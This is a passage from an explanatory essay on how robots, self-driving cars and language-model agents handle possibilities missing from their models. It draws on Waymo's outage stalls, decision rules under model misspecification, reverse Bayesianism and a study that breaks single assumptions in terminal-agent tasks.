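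The harm is clearer. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

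Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. A simple calculation with made-up timings shows how quickly such a group can fall behind. Suppose that 800 cars share 70 assistants and each answer takes two minutes, so the assistants can give 35 answers a minute. If each car needs help after every 40 minutes of driving, about 38 cars are stopped at any time, and an assistant is already helping each one. If each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving, about 450 cars are stopped at any time, roughly 12 times as many, and each stop lasts about 13 minutes.

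Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, and that they worked in smaller outages. The checks depended on few cars requesting them at once, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars request them for the same reason. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should help in the next power cut, but not when something else makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. Waymo would then need more assistants or a better way to decide which requests to answer first. It told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems.

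The loss from waiting is therefore not always 1. In July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If the loss from waiting is 10 in the earlier calculation, the robot should proceed unless more than one in four new kinds would cause a collision, so it should no longer wait when the proportion is one in 10.

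### Fitting the response to the situation

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, and many of Waymo's should have moved, so no single fallback would have worked for both. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) argue in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* that the success of any fixed fallback depends on its designers' assumptions, because they have to decide in advance what will trigger it and what it will do. A drone that returns to base whenever something unfamiliar happens also abandons its task and learns nothing for next time.

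The researchers distinguish three ways in which a situation can fall outside a system's design:

- The system has the right terms but has never met this combination of values, such as a car trained at ordinary speeds that has to drive at well over 100 mph.
- The sensors pick up what matters but the system has no term for it, such as a lane-following camera that meets snow for the first time.
- The sensors can't pick up the difference at all, such as a car near a volcano that can't tell lava from rock.

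One proposal is for the system to judge a few general features of any situation, such as how new and urgent it is, whether it helps or hinders the task, and how much control the system has. Psychologists use similar judgments, called appraisals, to explain human emotions. The system would then choose how to decide, for example by planning carefully when it has time or acting on a quick rule when it doesn't.

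This seems to suit the two San Francisco cases. After a collision, a stopped car has little reason to hurry and could do much harm by moving, which favours staying put. At a dark junction with an ambulance behind, delay does harm. But Wray and colleagues have not built such a system, and its appraisals would rely on the same sensors and terms as everything else. Cruise's software misjudged the type of collision and might have misjudged the urgency too, and in the lava example the car would detect nothing new to appraise.

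### Keeping to places where the model holds

Designers can avoid some of these decisions by restricting where the system works. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist argues for putting "boxes around our AI systems". Chess programs could overcome special cases with computing power, but roads have blizzards, tumbleweeds, sheets of styrofoam and many other rare hazards. Brooks thinks that without such limits, engineers spend decades finding and fixing these cases.

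He also observes that most successful AI products have a person somewhere who makes up for their mistakes. For example, the Roomba robot vacuum has a handle so that its owner can lift it when it gets stuck. In a living room, this takes little effort and someone is nearly always available to do it.

Confinement also makes the unmeasured number in the waiting calculation less important. Suppose the company keeps its robot to streets where only 0.05% of encounters are of a new kind. If one in 10 of these would cause a collision, the average loss from proceeding is 0.5, so the robot can proceed in both of the earlier cases. If fewer than 0.01% of encounters are of a new kind, it can proceed even if all of them would cause a collision.

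Restricting a system to certain conditions means giving up the work it could do outside them, though this loss can be small. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas before it withdrew them from freeways in November 2026. A car can also check this limit easily, because freeways are on its map. "Avoid unusual conditions" would be much harder to enforce, because the car would first have to recognise them. Conditions can also change within the limits, as they did when the power failed while Waymo's cars were in their normal service area.

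Brooks allows that a system could instead have the general abilities people use when something odd happens on the road, but he writes as if that were far off. His case is weaker now that large multimodal models can name things nobody put on a list, though a car would still have to do this reliably in a fraction of a second.

### Choosing for the worst case

A system that has to act in an open setting can look for an action that is acceptable whichever model is right. The max-min rule is a strict version of this approach. It compares each action's average result under every model in a set and chooses the action whose worst average is best.

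Suppose the robot can also creep past. Creeping costs 0.5 in lost time and reduces the expected cost of a collision by 90%. The table shows how the average cost of each action depends on how many new kinds would cause a collision.

| Action | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Creep past | 0.54 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the set contains only the first two models, the robot should creep past, because the worst result of doing so is 0.9. If the designers add the third model, the robot should wait. If they also add one in which a lorry hits any stationary robot from behind, waiting may become the worst choice. The rule doesn't require probabilities for the models, but the action it selects depends on which models the designers thought to include.

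Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from the worry that none of the models in the set is correct. They distinguish structured models, which the decision maker has reasons to take seriously, from unstructured ones, which are all other ways to assign probabilities to the same states. In its most tractable form, their criterion gives an action *f* the value

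V(f) = the minimum over every p of [the average utility of f under p + λ × the minimum over q in Q of R(p‖q)]

Here Q is the set of structured models, and p can be any model. R(p‖q) is the relative entropy from the doorway example, with p in place of the true distribution and q in place of the hypothesis. For each action, the criterion looks for the most damaging probabilities but adds a penalty that grows with their distance from Q, so far-fetched models count for less. A smaller λ means more fear of misspecification. With an infinite λ, only the models in Q count, and the criterion becomes max-min.

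Suppose Q contains only the model in which proceeding has a 1 in 25,000 chance of a collision. Putting the robot's costs into the criterion gives

robust cost of proceeding = λ × ln(1 + P × (e^(10,000/λ) − 1))

where P is that chance, 0.00004. The ordinary average cost is 0.4. The robust cost is 0.69 when λ is 10,000, and 1.28 when λ is 5,000. Waiting still costs 1, so the robot proceeds with the first setting and waits with the second. In effect, the second setting makes it plan for a collision chance of about 1 in 3,400.

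Now suppose the model rules the collision out, so that P is zero. The robust cost of proceeding is then zero for every λ, and the robot goes ahead however cautious its designers made it. This happens because the formula for relative entropy divides any probability that an alternative model gives the collision by zero, which makes the penalty infinite. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues state this property, which holds for every measure they call a divergence. If at least one model in Q gives the collision some probability, the criterion can take it into account.

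The researchers also define a broader class of distances without this property. A designer could use one to set a finite penalty for a collision that every model in Q rules out. But this helps only with events in the state space. All the alternative models assign probabilities over the same state space, so an event missing from it gets no weight in any of them.

A broad term such as "unmodelled collision" partly avoids this, as "anything solid in the lane" did for scooters, but it still leaves out other kinds of harm. A model that measured only the harm of hitting someone would miss the harm of dragging them afterwards.

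### Robustness without a model of the threat

All these methods need some description of what could go wrong. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that biological evolution copes without one. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Another economist, Milton Friedman, rejected the distinction, saying that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to "every conceivable event". The researchers reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor. Friedman's phrase also leaves out events that a person hasn't conceived of.

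Lehman and colleagues contrast two strategies. In "anticipate-and-train", which they consider typical of machine learning, engineers collect problems, imagine some further ones, train a single system on them and release it into a changing world. In "diversify-and-filter", a population keeps producing different designs, and the ones that can't cope with whatever happens next die out. Nobody has to foresee the threat, as long as some of the designs happen to survive it.

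They attribute evolution's success to four things. Lineages have to persist for very long periods, life keeps producing new variants, each species' adaptations create new tests for the others, and evolution can change any part of an organism, including the way it learns. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters it had never encountered.

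The same invasion is also evidence against their argument. The mussels outcompeted native species, which had also evolved but did not cope with the new arrival. Anyone who judges evolution by the species alive today is looking at the survivors, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Their example of cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years is less relevant than it looks, because the cicadas' defence is against a danger that kept coming back. A predator with a four-year cycle would coincide with a 16-year cicada every time the cicada emerged, but with a 17-year cicada only once in 68 years. The long cycle therefore protects the cicadas from a recurring predator even though they know nothing about it.

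Filtering can also remove a good design by chance, since Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that it removes "bad (or unlucky) bets". On a road, a bad design may kill someone. Wray and colleagues require a system to respond acceptably the first time, because a single failure may destroy it or do serious damage. Engineers could do the filtering in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, but a simulator contains only the hazards that its vocabulary can describe or generate.

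The benefit of using diverse models depends on whom it is meant to protect. Suppose an unforeseen situation has a 10% chance of making any given driving program fail, and a city has 1,000 robotaxis. If they all run one program, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 fail. If they are split evenly among ten programs that fail independently, that chance drops to one in 10 billion, but the chance that at least some cars fail rises from 10% to 65%. The average number of failed cars is 100 either way. A fire department that needs clear streets would benefit greatly from the ten programs, while a pedestrian in front of a randomly chosen car would face the same risk as with one.

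## Adding the missing possibility

A robot that waits, creeps past or keeps to familiar streets doesn't change its model. To account for the same thing next time, it needs to add the missing possibility to its list and give it a probability. Bayes' rule can't supply that probability. Philosophers and economists call adding a new possibility "awareness growth", and they disagree about how it should affect the probabilities of the old ones.

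### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the mapping robot gives a cell a 0.7 chance of being "wall" and a 0.3 chance of being "free". An engineer then adds a third possibility, "person", with a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities must now sum to 0.8. The simplest solution is to multiply each by 0.8, which gives 0.56 for "wall" and 0.24 for "free" and keeps "wall" seven-thirds as likely as "free".

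The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general rule in 2013 and named it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, and each had some probability, then

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

where P is the probability before the addition and P⁺ the probability after it. Ordinary Bayesian learning can strike a possibility off the list, and the survivors then share its probability in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø's rule runs this backwards. If the robot later establishes that nobody is in the cell, it drops "person", divides the other two probabilities by 0.8 and is back at 0.7 and 0.3.

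The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. An engineer could equally follow it by giving "person" 0.05, leaving 0.665 and 0.285 for the other two possibilities. The probability for "person" has to come from somewhere else, such as a count of how often people stand in similar cells, or the probability already assigned to a catch-all hypothesis in the model.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people revise their beliefs in this way. The experimenters showed 344 people an urn with 60 balls, 24 of them worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The participants didn't know these numbers, but they watched 20 draws and then estimated the chance of each prize. The experimenters then revealed that a second urn contained a new prize and tipped its 15 balls into the first, making clear that none of the added balls carried an old prize.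 The true chances of the old prizes therefore fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, still in the ratio of two to three.

The participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes, typically by around 10 percentage points each. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the ratio between those estimates did not change systematically. In the fourth, where the experimenters had warned people that new balls might appear and the new prize was large, the change was statistically significant but small. These are averages, and only 68 of 343 people kept their ratio exactly the same. Most of the others changed it slightly, some up and some down.

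In a second experiment, 174 people drew marbles from virtual urns and revised their estimates after every draw. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between the familiar colours again stayed about the same on average, but people usually lowered their estimate for unseen colours. The Good–Turing estimate never falls when a new colour appears, because the new colour adds to the number of kinds seen only once. People may have assumed that an urn holds just a few colours, in which case lowering the estimate is reasonable because each discovery leaves fewer to find.

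Both experiments are easy cases for the rule, because finding a green marble gives no one a reason to change their mind about whether red is more common than blue.

### When the new possibility explains old evidence

The robot's case is harder. Suppose it started with odds of 7 to 57 for "wall" against "free", since most of the floor is open, and then received one blocked scan. The scan multiplies the odds by 19, giving 133 to 57, or probabilities of exactly 0.7 for "wall" and 0.3 for "free".

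That calculation assumed that open floor blocks only 5% of scans, through sensor error. But a person standing on open floor blocks scans about as well as a wall does. If each patch of open floor is occupied a fifth of the time, open floor blocks 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95%, or 23% of scans. With this figure in place of 5%, the same scan leaves the odds for "wall" at about 1 to 2, a probability of 34%. The ratio rule would have given 56%. The most likely explanation of the scan, at 55%, is open floor with somebody on it.

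The two calculations add "person" to the list in different ways. The engineer made "person" a third alternative to "wall" and "free" when scaling down the old probabilities, but split "free" into floor with somebody on it and floor without when going back to the scan. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call these expansion and refinement. They describe a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat who has considered only whether the rent will go up. Realising that the landlord might sell is an expansion, because a sale excludes both of the old possibilities. Realising that interest rates might rise is a refinement, because it splits each old possibility in two. Giving the flight database a term for shut airspace, which doubled its list of situations, was also a refinement.

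Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism can fail in both cases. In one example of expansion, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late. They become convinced that the two are having an affair and aren't merely good friends. Then somebody else suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. "Affair" should now become less probable relative to "good friends", because the party would explain the visit without an affair.

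They also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity. Under this rule, an old possibility may gain or lose on its rivals overall, but its probability should stay the same if we assume that the truth lies within the old list. The rule works well for the addition of special relativity. Physicists who had never thought of the theory disagreed with later ones about whether everyone would measure the same speed of light, but both could agree on what to expect if Newton's theory were right.

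An example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani is a problem for the weaker rule too. Someone is about to see a fair British ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so "heads" and "lion" each get 50%. They then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If they think there is a one in five chance that this coin does, "lion" falls to 40% while "heads" stays at 50%. Given that the coin lands on either heads or a lion, the chance of a lion is now 40 out of 90, or 44%, whereas Awareness Rigidity would have kept it at 50%.

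Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs a rational person should hold fixed when awareness grows. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same if the weaker rule happens to hold for both of them and the new possibility doesn't favour one over the other. They acknowledge that this is true by definition, but engineers can still use it as a check. Before scaling down "wall" and "free" together, they can ask whether people could have caused any of the readings that favoured "wall".

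A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split the robot's revision into two steps. First the list grows while the starting odds stay at 7 to 57, and then the robot reinterprets the old scan. Steele and Stefánsson reject this kind of reply because they see nothing that would prompt the second step. In a program, though, the engineer can run the old data through the enlarged model, which seems to be the best procedure if the robot has stored its scans. If it kept only "wall, 70%", nobody can work out how much of that figure was due to people.

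Doubt about the old probabilities is another reason not to preserve them. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) gives an example in which a very small doubt is enough to change them. In airline terms, suppose an analyst has 90% confidence in a model that makes a flight equally likely to be late or on time, and 10% in a model that makes it twice as likely to be late as on time. The analyst always acts on whichever single model has the most confidence. Now the analyst adds a term for shut airspace. Each model could be extended in many ways, depending on how often closures and delays occur together. If the first model has ten extensions, each gets 9%. If the other model has only one, that extension gets 10%, so the analyst switches to it.

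The analyst has abandoned a model they were 90% confident in, even though every extension kept the ratio from its original model. This happens largely because the analyst picks a single model. An analyst who averaged over all the extensions would put the chance of a late flight at about 52% both before and after the discovery. But people often commit to one model, and discovering that it left something out is a fair reason to reconsider it. Schipper thinks reverse Bayesianism is most plausible for discoveries that don't overturn someone's whole outlook, and expects economists to find many more uses for it.

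### Changing the rules of Monopoly

These rules apply only after someone has thought of the new possibility. In the examples above, that person was an engineer, a friend or Albert Einstein. A statistical alarm can show that something is missing, but a program working without a person's help must also work out what it is.

The US military research agency DARPA ran a programme on this problem called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty). It defined a novel situation as one that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in an agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a simulator that the programme used to test agents on novel situations in Monopoly. One team writes a program to play the game, and a separate team changes the game without telling the first team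 how. The program has to respond at once, without stopping to retrain.

Some of the changes alter an attribute of something familiar. In the American edition, a player must own both Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, before building on either, because they form a colour group. If Boardwalk turns lime green, each property becomes its own group, and a player who notices can buy just one of them and start building. If both turn lime green, the change looks larger but barely affects how anyone should play.

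The simulator can also introduce a new kind of building, stretch each tax square over five spaces, or replace the two dice with up to five. More dice make short moves rarer. For example, a roll of three takes a player from Oriental Avenue to Connecticut Avenue, which is in the same colour group. The chance of rolling a three is 1 in 18 with two dice, 1 in 216 with three, and zero with four. Owning a colour group therefore brings in less rent, while the four railroads, which are spread around the board, remain valuable.

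Keeping the two teams apart is a strength because it stops programmers from preparing for the particular changes in the test. But many of the changes only give new values to familiar terms. A program that can represent colour groups and the number of dice can already represent a lime-green Boardwalk or a fifth die, and only has to detect the change. A new kind of building is closer to an unknown unknown, although the simulator's programmers still had to think of it first.

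### A model built for one question

Language models offer a much larger supply of possibilities. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that starts without a fixed model and writes a small one for each question. Their test questions concern made-up sports tournaments. A typical story gives the results of several canoe races and asks how strong each athlete is and who will win next time. The system works in five steps:

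1. A language model translates the results and questions into code. The code mentions quantities, such as an athlete's strength, that the system hasn't defined yet.
2. The language model writes down background knowledge that seems relevant, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists which quantities depend on which others.
4. It turns this material into a short program that can generate imaginary tournaments at random.
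5. A standard inference method runs the program many times, keeps the imaginary tournaments whose results match the real ones, and calculates the answers from those.

In the earlier steps, the language model produces several candidates, scores them and passes the best to the next step. The final step is ordinary probabilistic reasoning, so the answers are consistent with one another, but only within the probabilistic model the system has just written.

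In the experiment most relevant to missing possibilities, 20 people extended the stories with comments that would change their own predictions. One wrote that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and another that someone had pulled a shoulder muscle. No model written in advance included these possibilities. The system added them, multiplying pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink and by 0.7 after the injury. Another 20 people then answered questions about the expanded stories.

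The system's answers were closer to people's than those the same language model gave alone, with or without reasoning step by step in words. The advantage was greatest for the stories with added comments and smaller in the two simpler experiments (78 and 80 participants), and it disappeared for a sport that combined skiing and shooting. Wong and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled human judgments. They did not test whether an energy drink really adds 30% to anyone's strength, so a designer who wanted to rely on such a model would need to check its numbers against data.

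The system also had trouble with ideas that its examples didn't contain. One comment said that Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4. The system couldn't use this comment properly until the researchers gave it an example showing how to represent one event coming before another. After that, it handled such comments well. The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old, and the researchers expected stronger models to write better programs and also to perform better when used alone.

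A robot can go further and check a proposed possibility by looking. In Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, a household robot compares its task with its current model and asks a language model to suggest what is missing. If the robot needs a plate and has no record of one, the language model might suggest a plate in the kitchen fridge. The robot marks the suggestion "unknown" and records how to check it, in this case by standing in front of the open fridge. Its planner then includes these checks in the plan for the task. Suggestions can also cover the effects of actions, such as whether a button turns on the light. The robot records failed checks so that the language model doesn't keep proposing the same thing.

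This is a sensible safeguard against a language model's wrong guesses, although the robot relies on another AI model to interpret what its camera sees. A larger weakness is that Xiao and colleagues generate suggestions by looking for whatever keeps the robot from reaching its goal. The robot will look for an unlisted plate if it can't finish the task without one, but the system may never suggest an unlisted hazard that makes the task dangerous without preventing it.

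Other systems revise their models as they act. For example, *OPINE-World* (2026) works in unfamiliar environments from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It keeps a written description of the kinds of object it has encountered, a record of its uncertainty about them, and a Python program that predicts what will happen next.

The language model in these systems has a far larger vocabulary than a flight database, but still a limited one. It can also combine words to describe things that are new to it, much as "someone standing up and moving at the speed of a bicycle" describes an electric scooter. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which proposes pairing a language model with a program that verifies its models, acknowledges that even the best general model can't anticipate every new configuration of an open world. A language model may also fail to suggest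 something it could easily describe, as probably happened with the ImageNet photographs.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) shows how often this happens in ordinary computer work. The researchers tested terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands. They took tasks that such an agent could already do and broke one assumption behind its solution. For example, an agent might save its results in a folder on the unstated assumption that it has permission to write there. The researchers would make the folder read-only and leave the instructions and the marking scheme unchanged. The agent could still succeed by first restoring its write access.

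Their method, AGNI, automates this. GPT-5.5 solves the original task, and AGNI extracts the assumptions the solution relied on. It then designs a change that breaks one of those assumptions. The change might affect what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves the new version at least once without cheating.

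Seven models attempted each task five times. The table shows their success rates on the largest test set, which has 140 pairs of original and altered tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
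| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% (118 pairs) and from 56.2% to 39.8% (87 pairs). Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success after the change. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change and 12 points lower after it.

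The changes targeted GPT-5.5's assumptions, but the other models encountered them too. At least 90% of runs on each test set involved the altered part of the computer, and very few succeeded by avoiding it. The selection may slightly favour GPT-5.5, because AGNI discarded any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

More reasoning before each action helped some models. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

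To find out where the agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had a judge model label each step of each run. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something had changed about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its approach in 47.1%. The weaker agents were more likely to repeat a command that had already failed and to give up early. Since Grok-4.20 usually recognised that something had changed, an alarm reporting only that would have helped it little. The judge was based on GPT-5.5, so small differences between models may be unreliable.

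The researchers also ran the altered tasks with a sentence added to the instructions to tell the agents what had changed, without advising them what to do. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. A model with the average loss would go from 53% back up to about 75%. The agents had presumably met read-only folders many times in training, so they knew of the possibility but didn't think of it when they needed to. Steele and Stefánsson count this as unawareness too, because someone who overlooks a familiar possibility leaves it out of the decision, just like someone who has never heard of it.

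Training on altered tasks can reduce the problem. Singh and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. Its success on the original test tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on the altered ones only from 7.1% to 11.1%, so the gap grew. When they replaced half the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, success on the altered test tasks reached 29.5%, with no loss on the originals. Success on the altered tasks rose to 37.9% when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for good patterns of labels added at most one point, and one version made the results much worse.

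A different training method that used only ordinary tasks also improved success on the altered test tasks, reaching 26.3%, but it left a larger gap between ordinary and altered tasks. The gains carried over only weakly to a harder test set, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Singh and colleagues point out that they tested recovery from single, deliberately chosen changes in terminal tasks. Their results don't establish how agents would cope with several changes at once, very long jobs or open-ended use. They also warn that using language models to create and judge the tasks may have introduced biases that their checks missed, and they had the resources to train only a few models. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5, and the study didn't include any from Anthropic or Google, so today's best agents may well lose less performance when an assumption fails.
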